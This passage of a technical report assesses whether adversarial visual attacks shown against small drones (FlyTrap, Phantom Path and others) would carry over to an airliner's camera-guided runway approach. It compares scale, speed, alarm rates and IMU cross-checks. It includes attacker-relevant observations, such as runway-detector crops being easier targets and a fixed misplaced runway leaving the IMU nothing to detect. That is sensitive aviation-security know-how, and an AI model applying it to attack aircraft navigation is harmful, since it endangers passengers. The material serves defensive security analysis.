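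Research on small drones has gone further. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists temporal consistency as a defence against manipulated video, but warns that defences against visual deception have significant limitations in practice. Khazraei and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment with their simulated drone landing, in which GPS and inertial data exposed the larger deceptions unless the attacker falsified those data too.

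### What carries over to a runway approach

Without a direct test, the drone results have to be scaled to an airliner's approach. The differences are large:

| Test | Distance from the camera at the start | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlyTrap*, DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 5 m/s forward in one recorded flight | Not given |
| Ebine and colleagues, stationary camera | 0.8–1.3 m | 0 | 30 s |
| Ebine and colleagues, simulated flight | 60 m | Up to 5 m/s | 60 s |
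| Nemcovsky and colleagues, closed loop | About 50 m | 5 m/s | 9 s |
| Airliner approaching a runway | 6,000 m | 70 m/s | 85 s |

Distance is the greatest obstacle to copying the two attacks on motion estimates. From 2 km away, the example camera sees an area 3 km wide and 2 km high, if its images are 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. A surface that filled half that view, as in the stronger Phantom Path tests, would cover 3 square kilometres. The 30 m pattern that Nemcovsky and colleagues placed on a building would fill about 0.015% of the image, compared with 22% in their tests.

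These figures are less reassuring for a system that finds the runway and then examines a small crop around it. An object beside the runway fills a much larger share of the crop than of the whole image. An attacker also needs to make a runway detector mistake only one object, whereas visual odometry can draw on the entire scene. None of the four studies tested this arrangement.

The change in apparent size during an approach may be a smaller obstacle. A runway's image grows twelvefold between 6 km and 500 m. In the carried-drone tests of *FlyTrap*, the most effective patterns kept working from 12 m to 0.5 m, a 24-fold change. But those tests used a tracker whose workings the team knew completely, and the pattern was close enough for the camera to capture fine detail. At 6 km, an entire runway is only 15 pixels wide in the example camera's image.

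A long approach gives a check more chances to detect an attack, but this helps only if the check rarely gives false alarms. Suppose PercepGuard tested one group of images every second for 85 seconds, with independent results and the alarm rates from the drone videos. It would raise at least one alarm in 91% of consistent attacks, but also in 45% of normal approaches, far above the 3% false-alarm allowance used earlier to calculate a landing camera's gate.

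An airliner's slow response also limits the harm from a brief deception, provided the system rejects it quickly. The aircraft barely moves sideways in the first second after a bank command, whereas a small drone can move several metres within a few seconds of a false output. But the slow response makes a late alarm more dangerous, because the airliner also needs several seconds to begin moving back.

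The strongest protection is that the runway can't move. An attack like the one on the person-following drones would have to keep the runway's apparent size constant while the aircraft flew towards it. In the example 2 km from the threshold, the runway's image should widen by 3.4 pixels over two seconds. With a typical width error of half a pixel in each image, the missing growth would be nearly five standard deviations. The IMU and a reliable starting speed would rule out the explanation that the runway was retreating.

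A navigation-grade IMU would also reject errors as large as those in the Phantom Path and visual-odometry tests. The radio attack would be harder to detect because its smallest shift implied a speed error close to the drift of a good inertial system. That shift still moved the touchdown by 18 m. None of the four studies tested a full-size runway that stays in the wrong place, which would leave the IMU nothing to detect.
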